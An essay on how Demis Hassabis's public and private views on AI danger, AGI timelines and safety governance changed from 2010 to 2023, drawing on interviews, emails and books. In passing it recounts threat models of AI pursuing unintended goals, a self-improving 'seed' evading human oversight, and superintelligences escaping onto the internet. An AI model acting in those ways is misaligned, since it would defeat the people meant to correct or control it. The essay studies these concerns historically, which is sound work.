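# Demis Hassabis on the danger of AI, from "many decades away" in 2015 to the 2023 extinction statement and after

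## DeepMind's founders and the danger of AI, 2010 to 2014

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded the London company DeepMind in 2010. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, in 2023. The result, Google DeepMind, is one of the few laboratories that build the most capable AI models. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He was chief executive of Google DeepMind until August 2026, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). He is now its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

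Hassabis's public remarks about the danger of AI are hard to reconcile. At a news conference in 2015 he said that "we're many, many decades away" from any technology that people need to worry about, according to TweakTown's *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers*. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He may have changed his mind in those eight years, or he may have believed much the same thing throughout and changed what he stressed. Knowing what he and his co-founders thought before 2015 helps to tell which.

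Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is AI that matches the full range of human cognitive abilities. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. The usual worry is that people will build a system more capable than themselves, that it will pursue goals different from what they wanted, even without malice, and that they will notice too late to correct it or switch it off.

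Hassabis might have changed his mind about three things: timing (when powerful AI will arrive), severity (how bad the result could be), and present action (what companies and governments should do now). A forecast of timing is called a timeline. A person can change their view on one of these without changing the others, though people often conflate them. Someone who expects AGI in fifty years can still think that it might kill everyone. If their timeline then shrinks to ten years, they may start calling for regulation without having revised their view of the danger. The 2015 remark was about timing and included a conclusion about present action, that there was no need to worry yet. The 2023 sentence was about severity and present action, and gave no date.

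### A company founded to build AGI

In August 2010 Hassabis gave a talk in San Francisco at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the idea that self-improving machines will set off an explosion of intelligence. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, an article for 1843 magazine, describes him stalling on stage before he could bring himself to name his goal, AGI. He proposed borrowing the brain's general methods of processing information. He thought researchers who wrote out rules by hand had missed the subtlety of the mind, and that those who copied the brain's physical wiring were working at the wrong level.

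Hassabis had also come to the conference to raise money. Peter Thiel, the investor who funded it, went on to supply £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. The company officially began that November. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) wrote up, Hassabis recalled a two-step business plan: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else.

That plan doesn't mention danger, but *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a history of DeepMind for which Hassabis gave more than thirty hours of interviews, shows that he had ideas about how AGI could go wrong and how to prevent it. According to a passage quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, he thought the best chance of safe AI lay in a "singleton", a single project with no rivals to race against, and he imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to build superintelligence carefully. This suggests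 he didn't think the technology was harmless. The theory is also very convenient for the head of the leading project, because it implies that the best way to make AI safe is for his own project to succeed.

Hassabis founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend from his youth, and Shane Legg, a New Zealander he met in 2009 when both were researchers at University College London. By then Legg had written a doctoral thesis titled "Machine Super Intelligence". He became DeepMind's chief scientist and left the clearest dated record of what any of the three believed.

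### Legg's forecast

In 2011 Legg gave an interview to LessWrong, a forum that was discussing AI risk long before the subject was widely taken seriously. The interviewer asked him for the years by which human-level machine intelligence would be 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely, assuming that no war or other catastrophe interrupted progress. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. On 31 December he wrote that his forecast was unchanged, and described it as a curve with its peak at 2025, its mean at 2028 and a long tail of later dates. He also expected that within eight years there would be an "impressive proto-AGI", a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language.

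Time reported in a 2023 profile that Legg had first settled on the date more than two decades earlier, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and that he still held to it. For most of that period, the majority of AI researchers dismissed such forecasts.

Legg was far less precise about severity. The interviewer asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. Legg thought that humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but that it made a big difference whether this happened within a year of human-level AI or within a million years. For extinction within a year, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and he doubted that anyone had a good estimate. This range is better read as an admission of ignorance than as a forecast of doom, and it applies only if developers build AI badly. Still, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this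 century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. DeepMind's chief scientist was ranking AI with pandemics twelve years before Hassabis signed a statement that did the same.

His views on what to do now were more mixed. He wanted much more money spent on the problem, but thought the main obstacle was cultural, because the study of AI's risks would stay on the fringe until people took seriously the idea of human-level AI within their own lifetimes. He did not think researchers could prove AI safe before working on AGI, because nobody yet knew what an AGI would look like, and abstract analysis of an unknown machine would be unreliable. He also saw a danger in raising the alarm. He said public awareness was too low, but that an arms race might result if large companies or governments secretly panicked.

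That last worry gives someone who takes the danger seriously a reason to sound calm in public. Hodson, writing five years after the sale to Google, reported that DeepMind also thought it had to be careful not to scare the public with the prospect of AGI. This doesn't prove that Hassabis was holding back in 2015, but it makes a reassuring remark from him weaker evidence of what he believed than the same remark from someone with no such motive.

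Legg's opinions are only limited evidence of what Hassabis thought. Legg told Time that he often raised AGI, its likely date and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted, so Hassabis had very likely heard these views too, but he may not have shared Legg's timeline. The founders did write jointly about AI in *General Purpose Learning Machines*, a short essay for the website Edge (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015). They said they had spent years arguing that AI was making rapid progress and that people should think very seriously about its safety and ethics.

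### The conversation at SpaceX

In 2012 Hassabis met Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, at a conference, and later visited him at SpaceX's rocket factory. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, describes their conversation in the canteen. Musk said he wanted to reach Mars so that human consciousness would survive a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, since machines might become superintelligent and even decide to dispose of humanity. Musk was silent for almost a minute. He then decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor its work.

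If this is accurate, the man the press later portrayed as the alarmist, in contrast to Hassabis, got at least some of his alarm from Hassabis. It would also mean that in 2012 Hassabis thought superintelligence dangerous enough to mention alongside a world war, a view close to the statement he signed in 2023.

The story rests on the participants' memories, though, and Isaacson published it eleven years after the event. In *Complaint*, his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI laboratory he had co-founded in 2015, Musk (2024) stated that Hassabis "emphasized the potential dangers" of AI at the SpaceX meeting and that his own concern grew afterwards. This shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because Musk's lawyers borrowed some of Isaacson's wording a few paragraphs later, and a plaintiff who wants to show a long record of worrying about AI isn't a neutral source on when he began to worry.

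There is better evidence for why Musk invested. In a CNBC interview, which Emerj's catalogue of his statements about AI dates to 17 June 2014, he said he had put money into DeepMind and another AI company, Vicarious, to keep an eye on the field. He said this only two years after the meeting, and before he had a rival laboratory to promote. Nobody seems to have recorded at the time who first brought up the danger in the canteen, and the only sources for that are Isaacson's account and the complaint.

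### The sale to Google

Musk soon described DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, and the two began to argue about AI. Isaacson reports a heated exchange at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk said that without safeguards AI might replace humans and drive them to extinction. Page asked why that would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence and even consciousness. He said it would just be the next stage of evolution, and accused Musk of being a "specist", someone biased towards his own species.

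Musk was dismayed to hear at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy it themselves. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour on Skype in an upstairs closet trying to talk Hassabis out of the sale. Musk argued that Page should not control the future of AI, but he failed to change Hassabis's mind. On 27 January 2014 Google confirmed the purchase without naming a price. Press reports at the time put it between $400 million and $500 million, according to *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). Hodson later put the price at $600 million.

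Accounts differ on why Hassabis sold. Hodson wrote that DeepMind had plenty of cash and didn't need a buyer. The *Book review* of Mallaby's history reports that DeepMind was under growing financial strain, that its early backer Thiel had declined to invest further in late 2012, and that Hassabis was tired of fundraising. According to the review, Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Facebook because Mark Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing, and he preferred Google to Musk mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power. Sources conflict on which of the two would have left DeepMind more independence.

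Hassabis did get conditions from Google when it bought DeepMind. News reports of the sale, including The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, mentioned an AI ethics board that Google was setting up as part of the deal. Hodson later learned from anonymous sources close to the two companies that they had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It gave control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it, to an Ethics Board on which all three founders had seats. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, and the board's membership was secret. According to the *Book review*, Suleyman had pushed hardest for such a body.

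The agreement is some evidence that the founders expected AGI fairly soon and feared it, since it would be odd to pay senior barristers to draft terms for a machine that is many, many decades away. But it does not prove this, because the same clause was useful to the founders even if they thought AGI was remote and benign. It stopped Google from taking sole control of their most valuable work and put them on the body that would decide, so founders who cared only about independence would have asked for much the same thing.

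Hassabis also sold on the condition that Google keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. This addressed a different danger, people misusing the technology, which doesn't depend on AGI arriving. The condition is therefore little evidence of when he expected AGI, but it shows that he was already acting on a risk from AI in 2014.

Hassabis discussed the ethics board that year with MIT Technology Review, as quoted in 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*. He said Google needed to be "cognizant of" possible harms from advanced AI. "We're still playing Atari games currently," he added with a laugh, referring to DeepMind's best-known program at the time, which had taught itself to play old video games. "But we are on the first rungs of the ladder." The magazine's writer took the board as a strong sign that Hassabis expected swift progress, though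 a reader could just as easily have been reassured.

### Musk's warnings of 2014

After losing the company, Musk took his worries to the public. In the CNBC interview in June, he brought up the *Terminator* films and said that there were "some scary outcomes" to avoid, according to Fortune (2017). At a Vanity Fair conference he gave a short version of the standard argument about badly chosen goals, in which a system told to eliminate spam email might conclude that the best method was to eliminate humans. He thought people probably could not escape on his rockets, because the apocalypse might well follow them from Earth.

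In November Musk went further in a comment on the website Edge, beneath a piece featuring the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on AI. The comment soon vanished, but Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* preserved the text. Musk wrote that progress in AI, by which he did not mean narrow AI, was "incredibly fast", and that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or "10 years at most". He granted that the leading companies recognised the danger and had taken great steps to ensure safety, but he doubted their belief that they could control digital superintelligences and keep the bad ones from escaping onto the internet.

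Some readers suspected a hoax. In *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a LessWrong discussion from that week, one commenter thought the ten-year limit too overconfident and inarticulate to be Musk's. But International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reported that his spokespeople had confirmed the comment, and SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* reported that it was deleted because he had meant it to be private. His intent to keep it private arguably makes it better evidence of what he believed than his remarks on stage.

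Musk never defined "seriously dangerous", so his forecast is hard to score. No superintelligence had escaped onto the internet by November 2024, when his ten years ran out, so on the natural reading he was wrong. But his forecast was not wild by the standards of Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief scientist, who in 2011 put the chance of human-level AI at 10 per cent by 2018 and 50 per cent by 2028. Musk's window of 2019 to 2024 falls between those dates. Hassabis's 2015 estimate of many, many decades was further from Legg's than Musk's was.

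## What Hassabis said and did about AI danger, 2015 to 2017

Hassabis gave forecasts of powerful AI on at least five occasions in 2015, first in an essay he wrote with colleagues for Edge. They complained that some people had become too optimistic and were predicting that human-level AI "might be just around the corner", and answered, "It's not." They expected the remaining problems to take "a generation of talented researchers", and thought the wait would help by giving the field time to work on safety and ethics. They said little about how bad the danger might be, except that the reality was "not so extreme" as the doomsday images in the media.

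A generation is normally twenty to thirty years, which would put AGI between 2035 and 2045. This was later than Legg's central estimate of 2028, but within his range. Legg may have changed his mind since 2011, or the founders may have chosen a phrase vague enough for all three to accept.

In February 2015, Hassabis spoke alone and gave a longer timeline than before. DeepMind had just published a paper in Nature on its Atari program, which had learned to play 49 games. At a news conference, he said that any technology people need to worry about was "many, many decades away". He immediately added that "it's good to start the conversation now", as TweakTown reported, because people can use any powerful technology for good or bad. He also told Bloomberg that DeepMind's ultimate goal was smart, general-purpose machines, "but we're many decades off from doing that", according to SiliconANGLE's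 *How Google's new AI plays video games like a human* (2015).

His forecast to Bloomberg was about AGI, but at the news conference he made a much broader claim, about when anything in AI would be worth worrying about. That claim is hard to reconcile with his own conduct. When he sold DeepMind a year earlier, he made Google agree to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use, and a weapon can be dangerous without AGI. The charitable explanation is that he was thinking of machines taking over and generalised too freely.

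### The BBC, the British Museum and an old rival

Hassabis gave his fullest answer about danger that year to the BBC. In *Google's Demis Hassabis*, Ahmed presented it as a response to Musk and to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had told the BBC in late 2014 that AI could end the human race. The interview almost certainly dates from 2015, because Ahmed mentions the film *Ex Machina*, released that January, but not DeepMind's Go program, which made headlines worldwide in January 2016.

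Hassabis told Ahmed that there were "valid concerns" and that people should debate them now, decades before anyone built something powerful enough to worry about, to have the answers ready. He called *Terminator* extremely unrealistic. He worried less about people deliberately building AI to control weapons than about "unintended things - something you might have missed", which is a mild version of the usual worry about AGI.

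He opposed regulation for the time being, saying it was "much too early" because nobody yet knew what to regulate. He expected researchers to learn over the next decade how to build the goals of AI systems and what values to give them, and thought governments could then draw on that work for a regulatory framework. That would put the rules at around 2025, so his later calls for oversight are less of a reversal than they look.

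On 21 October Hassabis had a video chat with Dario De Toffoli, an old rival from games tournaments. De Toffoli recalled once asking him as a joke whether he was going to build the androids from *Blade Runner*, and asked how far he had got (De Toffoli, 2015, *Transcript of Demis Hassabis Interview with Dario De Toffoli*). Hassabis said it was going well, but that "it's many decades away, the full thing". He knew the remark wasn't private, because he had already checked that De Toffoli was recording. But nobody had brought up danger, and he had little reason to reassure an audience of games players.

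Earlier that month, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion at Go, a board game that had long been too difficult for computers. DeepMind was keeping the result secret until January, but Hassabis hinted to De Toffoli at "quite a big surprise" in a few months. He therefore already knew about this major advance when he said AGI was still many decades away.

Two weeks later, on 4 November, he gave a public lecture at the British Museum for the Royal Television Society and the Institution of Engineering and Technology. Bell (2015) reported in *Will smart machines out-create us?* that he said human-level AI "is many decades away" but that "we should start the debate now". This was the same timescale he had given for danger in February. The lecture therefore rules out the defence that in February he was forecasting only danger and might privately have expected a harmless AGI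 much sooner.

When an audience member asked about Hawking's fears, Hassabis said he'd had a long chat with Hawking, who he thought "was quite reassured" once they had discussed DeepMind's approach. He granted that there were "big issues", but said that the problems were "much more prosaic at the moment" and that it was easy to get carried away with science fiction. By March 2017, however, Hawking was telling The Times that humanity needed "some form of world government", partly to keep AI from becoming powerful enough to kill everyone by accident, according to International Business Times' *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*.

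On four of the five occasions in 2015, all but the chat with De Toffoli, Hassabis also called for preparations to start. Newspapers could easily quote the forecast and leave out the rest, which made him sound more complacent than he was. But he proposed nothing that would have slowed DeepMind down. He wanted debate, ethics committees and research, all of which were already under way there.

### The rebuke of Musk and Gates

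Hassabis criticized other people's warnings most sharply in March 2017, at a meeting of the Cambridge Society for the Application of Research. He rebuked Musk and Bill Gates there, according to International Business Times, which cited The Times. He didn't think it "very helpful" for people who were incredible in their own domains to comment on "something they actually know very little about", and said that the general fearfulness was driving reasoned debate away.

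This is a complaint about expertise and tone, and doesn't address whether Musk was wrong. In the same article, Hassabis says the real danger would come from a self-improving "seed", an AI that could rewrite its own source code without human oversight. That is more alarming than anything he said in the 2015 interviews, and close to what Musk feared.

Two months earlier the two men had sat on the same panel at a conference in Asilomar, California, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technology. Musk had given the institute $10 million in 2015, according to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018). The panel's two questions, according to the programme (Future of Life Institute, 2017), were what would probably happen if someone developed human-level AI and what people could do now to make a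 good outcome more likely. All nine panellists agreed that superintelligence was possible, as The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn't kill us* (2017) reported. So Hassabis didn't regard Musk's subject as fantasy, though this doesn't show that he thought superintelligence was dangerous.

They did disagree about timing. On 19 February 2016 Musk wrote to his colleagues at OpenAI that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two to three years, though perhaps not 50 per cent. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them, so he may have inflated the number to make his team hurry. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had come from Google, replied that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. OpenAI (2024) published Musk's email during its legal dispute with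 him.

By July 2017, though, Sutskever was writing to Musk that there might be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" within as little as four years, given the right algorithm. He expected researchers to find that algorithm after another two to four years of experiments. Hassabis could fairly say that Musk was no expert, but by then Musk was getting his short timelines from experts like Sutskever.

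Hassabis and Musk disagreed most sharply about how to make AI safe. Hassabis preferred a singleton, a project without rivals, and that idea itself frightened Musk. In a 2016 email, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*. Both men thought that AGI could go catastrophically wrong, but Hassabis thought competition made this more likely, while Musk thought a monopoly did, at least if someone else ran it.

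### The safety board meets at SpaceX

In August 2015 DeepMind's safety board met at SpaceX, and Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended. According to a passage of Mallaby's history quoted in the *Book review*, the two men learned DeepMind's plans and later used them to "double-cross" Hassabis. In December Musk, the investor Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, a rival laboratory, and Hoffman became one of its donors. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry, and that believers in the singleton saw OpenAI's founding as the Fall.

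The meeting can't have given Musk the idea, though, because on 25 May Altman had written to him that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. By 24 June Altman had a plan, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, for a starting team of seven to ten people, a building, and a mission to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest".

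Testifying in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk traced the company's founding to Larry Page calling him a "specieist", as Fortune (2026) reported. But his emails from the time suggest that Hassabis mattered too. In a 2016 email, Musk called a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding "extremely alarming", according to Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at another dinner was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?"

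Altman's emails show that Musk was already discussing a competitor when he heard DeepMind's safety plans at the SpaceX meeting. This weakens the claim that the meeting led to OpenAI, but it gives Hassabis more reason to feel aggrieved.

At the meeting, Hassabis asked powerful outsiders to discuss the safety of what he was building, six months after telling reporters that there was nothing to worry about for many, many decades. He may also have hoped that a board with Musk and Hoffman on it would keep two possible rivals on his side, but if so, it failed.

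### The email on open-source AI

On 2 January 2016 Hassabis emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket and to question OpenAI's approach. Musk and his colleagues had been giving interviews in favour of open-source AI, which means publishing the code so that anyone can use it. Hassabis wrote that this was not "some sort of panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". He said there were many good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might "increase the risk to the world". He linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. The email became part of the court record in Musk's lawsuit, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) printed the full text.

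Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever, who summarised the post's argument. It assumes a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves so fast that nobody has time to react, and that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. Under those assumptions, publishing all AI research would let someone unscrupulous with an enormous amount of hardware build an unsafe AI from it, skipping the work of making it safe.

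Sutskever didn't dispute this. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI got closer, and that OpenAI didn't have to share its science at all, although sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to show that Musk had never expected it to give AGI away. The exchange also shows that Hassabis's argument was better received than he probably knew.

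The email fits with what he had said publicly about openness. At the British Museum two months earlier, someone asked him whether DeepMind's published code might fall into the wrong hands. He answered that DeepMind published almost everything, but might not always do so and would have to decide case by case.

The email fits less well with his remarks about danger. If people had nothing to worry about for many decades, a laboratory that was a few weeks old was hardly doing something very dangerous by promising to share its code. One possible reconciliation is that habits of openness are hard to reverse, and a hard takeoff would leave no time to reverse them. That argument holds whether AGI is ten years away or fifty, and Hassabis gave no date in the email.

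He also had a commercial reason to object, because OpenAI was competing with him for researchers and its openness helped it recruit them. Google had similar concerns. According to Digitpatrox, Brockman told Musk a few months later that Google's policy staff wanted to talk because they worried that OpenAI might persuade the public that keeping AI code closed was wrong. So the email is good evidence that Hassabis took the hard-takeoff argument seriously, but weaker evidence that safety was his only reason for writing.

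### Project Mario

Hassabis's most persistent precaution was trying to limit Google's control over DeepMind, which it owned. DeepMind already had its Ethics Board agreement, but its leaders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, in an effort called Project Mario. They reasoned that no single corporation should control such powerful AI.

They didn't get it. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had called off the talks and that DeepMind had told its staff the month before. According to the *Book review*, Mallaby describes significant tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who comes across as a bit short-sighted about AI's potential. Google's founders understood it better, but they were no longer active enough in the company to compensate. After the talks failed, Hassabis's influence over AGI depended on his position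 inside Google.

Even if Hassabis believed his own forecast, he had good reason to settle the matter early, because Google would be less willing to give up AGI the closer it came. He had made much the same argument to the BBC for debating the dangers decades ahead. So we can't infer much about his timeline from the negotiation or the original agreement.

### Prudence or understatement

Hassabis may have meant what he said. Someone who thinks AGI is forty years off and might be catastrophic should want a safety board, a debate about publishing and a contract about control early on. He told the public that safety work should start early, and he had started it in private. His conversation with De Toffoli supports this reading, because he gave the same forecast to a friend when nobody had mentioned danger.

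But he also had several reasons to sound calm. DeepMind was wary of frightening people, and he thought it was too soon for regulation, which frightened people tend to demand. Within weeks of each other, he also gave estimates of "a generation" and "many, many decades", which can't both have been his considered view. He has since said that he and his co-founders saw AGI as a 20-year project from the start in 2010. That would contradict everything he said about timing in 2015, though he was speaking with hindsight.

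On timing, he was probably sincere but careless. The case that he understated the severity is stronger. If Isaacson's account is right, he had warned Musk in 2012 that machines might decide to dispose of humanity, and in January 2016 he wrote to Musk about risk to the world. In his public remarks of 2015, he spoke only of "unintended things" and science-fiction scenarios. His talk at the British Museum gave no hint that he was more worried than that, but within two months he told Musk that a new laboratory's plan to share its code was "actually very dangerous".

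## Shorter forecasts and the extinction statement, 2018 to May 2023

In 2018 OpenAI released GPT, the first in its series of language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Hassabis thought this approach was a dead end. DeepMind's original business plan, as quoted by Mallaby, had listed "that language is intelligence expressed" among the field's mistaken hypotheses, and Hassabis hadn't changed his mind.

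Hassabis's main objection was the grounding problem. A program that learns only how words relate to other words can't connect them to things in the world. It can store the sentence "a dog has legs" and still not find the legs in a picture of a dog. Hassabis used to ask himself how much he would know if he had read all of Wikipedia. He decided he would know quite a lot, but probably not that a dropped glass smashes. He thought a machine had to act in the world to understand it, either in a robot's body or in a simulation. Around 2017 DeepMind built a simulation called Gaia, full of irregular trees and grass, where programs were meant to learn by trial and error to do things like pick apples. But Gaia was too complex for the computers of the time, and a program that never found an apple got no reward to learn from.

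Mallaby told the story of Gaia in the UX Magazine interview *Inside The Infinity Machine*. He also said that Hassabis reversed his position in 2020, when GPT-3 came out and its answers were too good to dismiss as regurgitation. Hassabis later told Mallaby that language was more grounded than he had thought, partly because the people who test and correct the models have experienced the world themselves. He had also overestimated the variety of human life. Five or ten years earlier, he said, he might have guessed that there were around 10^50 possible human behaviours, but the internet's roughly fourteen trillion words, a little over 10^13, seemed to capture most of them.

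These numbers are very loose, but they are the best evidence that his timeline shortened. After ChatGPT's release, Hassabis said that "five or ten years ago" he would have expected a model trained on the whole internet to be "pathetic", which would have shown researchers that they were many orders of magnitude away from understanding civilisation. That period includes 2015, and someone who expected this could sincerely say that AGI was many decades away, though he might still have hoped to reach it sooner through games and simulations. GPT-3 didn't fully convince him that large models were enough. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they were a "necessary, but probably insufficient" part of an AGI.

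Hassabis changed his mind about how to make AI safe in the same period. As his long negotiation for independence from Google faded, he gave up on binding agreements. *williamkiely's Shortform*, on LessWrong, quotes him telling Mallaby that "Safety isn't about governance structures." He thought a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis, and that principles drafted years in advance would probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He thought it was better to earn Google's trust and be involved when a safety question came up. He called this moving "from idealist to realist". Someone who had lost the negotiation would also be tempted to reach this conclusion. Mallaby, speaking to Goldsmith in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, called it a "flimsy scaffolding of reassurance".

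### From caution to wartime

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the *Book review* of Mallaby's history, OpenAI hurried the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic, a rival laboratory, was about to launch a similar product. Hassabis said in July 2023 that several laboratories already had models of roughly the same ability, and that the public's appetite for them surprised them all. So he probably learned little from ChatGPT about how close AGI was, but its release changed the competition he faced.

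He at first called for restraint. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said in TIME's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023), an interview published on 12 January. He compared some AI developers to experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material", and said AI was "on the cusp" of making tools that could deeply damage human civilisation. In February 2015 he had said any technology worth worrying about was many, many decades away, and less than eight years later he thought it was nearly here. The interview's examples of danger were mostly about misuse, such as chemical weapons and hacking, so he may not have meant AGI, but he had underestimated how soon misuse would matter.

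In early 2022, DeepMind published Chinchilla, research showing how to get more capable models from the same computing power. Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind's ethics board had discussed whether publishing it might help less scrupulous companies. DeepMind went ahead, he said, partly because "we weren't the only people to know". He added that the field might soon have to stop publishing so openly, because some readers, including nation states, used the shared research without contributing to it.

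By spring he sounded different. About five months after ChatGPT's release, he told Mallaby that "This is wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn", according to the *Book review*. On 20 April Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put him in charge of the combined group. In a memo published by Google DeepMind (2023), he told his staff that building AI safely and responsibly required them to work with "greater speed". He may have believed in both January and April that a race was dangerous, but decided that he had to avoid losing it.

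At a Wall Street Journal conference on 2 May, Hassabis said AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away", because he saw no reason for progress to slow down and thought it might accelerate. Bove (2023) reported the forecast in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* and wrote that Hassabis also promised that DeepMind's work on AGI wouldn't put civilisation at risk anytime soon, because its priority was adding AI to products. Four weeks later he signed the extinction statement.

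### Was it always a 20-year project?

Hassabis has since said that AGI is arriving roughly when he planned. In a podcast in August 2024 he said that DeepMind had begun in 2010 as a 20-year project and was on track, and he made the same claim in June 2025. That schedule ends in 2030, but his 2015 forecasts of "many decades" pointed to 2045, even if "many" means just three.

| When | What Hassabis said | Implied date of AGI |
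|---|---|---|
| 2010, as he later recalled | A 20-year project | 2030 |
| 2015, with colleagues | "A generation" of researchers | 2035 to 2045 |
| 2015, alone | "Many decades" | 2045 or later |
| May 2023 | "A few years, maybe within a decade" | By 2033 |

The predicted wait for AGI would have shrunk between 2015 and 2023 even if Hassabis had never changed his mind. Had he stuck to 2045, AGI would have been 22 years away in 2023. He said instead that it could be within ten, which brings the date forward by at least 12 years, or by only two if measured from the early end of "a generation". Because he said "could", 2033 may have been a date he thought possible rather than his best guess. If so, the table exaggerates the change.

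Hassabis may simply have come to expect AGI sooner. GPT-3 gave him a good reason to revise his forecast, and his guess about human behaviours suggests that he had once thought the problem much bigger. But this doesn't explain the 20-year plan, unless he expected AGI by 2030 when he founded DeepMind, lengthened his forecast by 2015, and later shortened it.

Hassabis may instead have expected AGI around 2030 all along and said in public that it was further off. Mallaby told Goldsmith that, according to Hassabis, Hassabis and Legg projected in 2009 and 2010 that AI would be very powerful by around 2030. The two had met at a lecture on safety where Legg predicted machines cleverer than humans by about that date. Legg certainly believed this, because his written forecast of 2011 had its mean at 2028. Hassabis can also be secretive. When Mallaby learned from others about Hassabis's fight with Google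 over control of DeepMind, Hassabis's general counsel tried to tell Mallaby that he couldn't publish it. Still, hiding a negotiation isn't the same as misstating a forecast, and Hassabis gave the long forecast even to an old games rival in a friendly chat.

The 20 years may also have been an ambition that he later remembered as a forecast. A founder can plan to finish in 20 years and privately think it will probably take longer. Hassabis joked in the 2024 podcast that 20-year projects usually stay 20 years away. When progress sped up, the plan turned out to be about right, and he could easily have come to remember it as a prediction, especially since his co-founder had made one. His April 2023 memo recalled that in 2010 "many people" had thought general AI was decades away, which he had also said publicly in 2015.

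The last explanation seems the most likely, combined with some real shortening of his forecasts after GPT-3. It doesn't require him to have misled anyone in 2015, and it fits what he told Mallaby about his mistakes. He also used "on track" fairly loosely. In the same podcast he said he wouldn't be surprised if AGI came in the next decade, which could mean as late as 2034.

### The letter he refused to sign

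In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, which called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the developers couldn't arrange the pause quickly. Bove reported that more than 1,000 people signed, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also signed.

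Hassabis refused, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He told Mallaby that a six-month moratorium "doesn't help", because only the signatories would stop, China wouldn't, and nobody could monitor it. He also thought a pause could make things worse. If chips and data centres kept improving during a ten-year moratorium, he said, by the end a clever programmer in a garage would have as much computing power as a data centre has now, and anyone could join the race. He said the race was already insane, but there were only a few leading companies and their leaders all knew each other.

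Mallaby thought Hassabis had a point, and the argument does work against a long pause in research that lets hardware keep improving. But the letter asked for six months, and chips don't improve nearly enough in that time to fit a data centre's computing power in a garage. The letter also called for verification and for everyone important to take part, though it didn't explain how to achieve either. So Hassabis had good grounds to call the pause impractical but much weaker grounds to call it dangerous.

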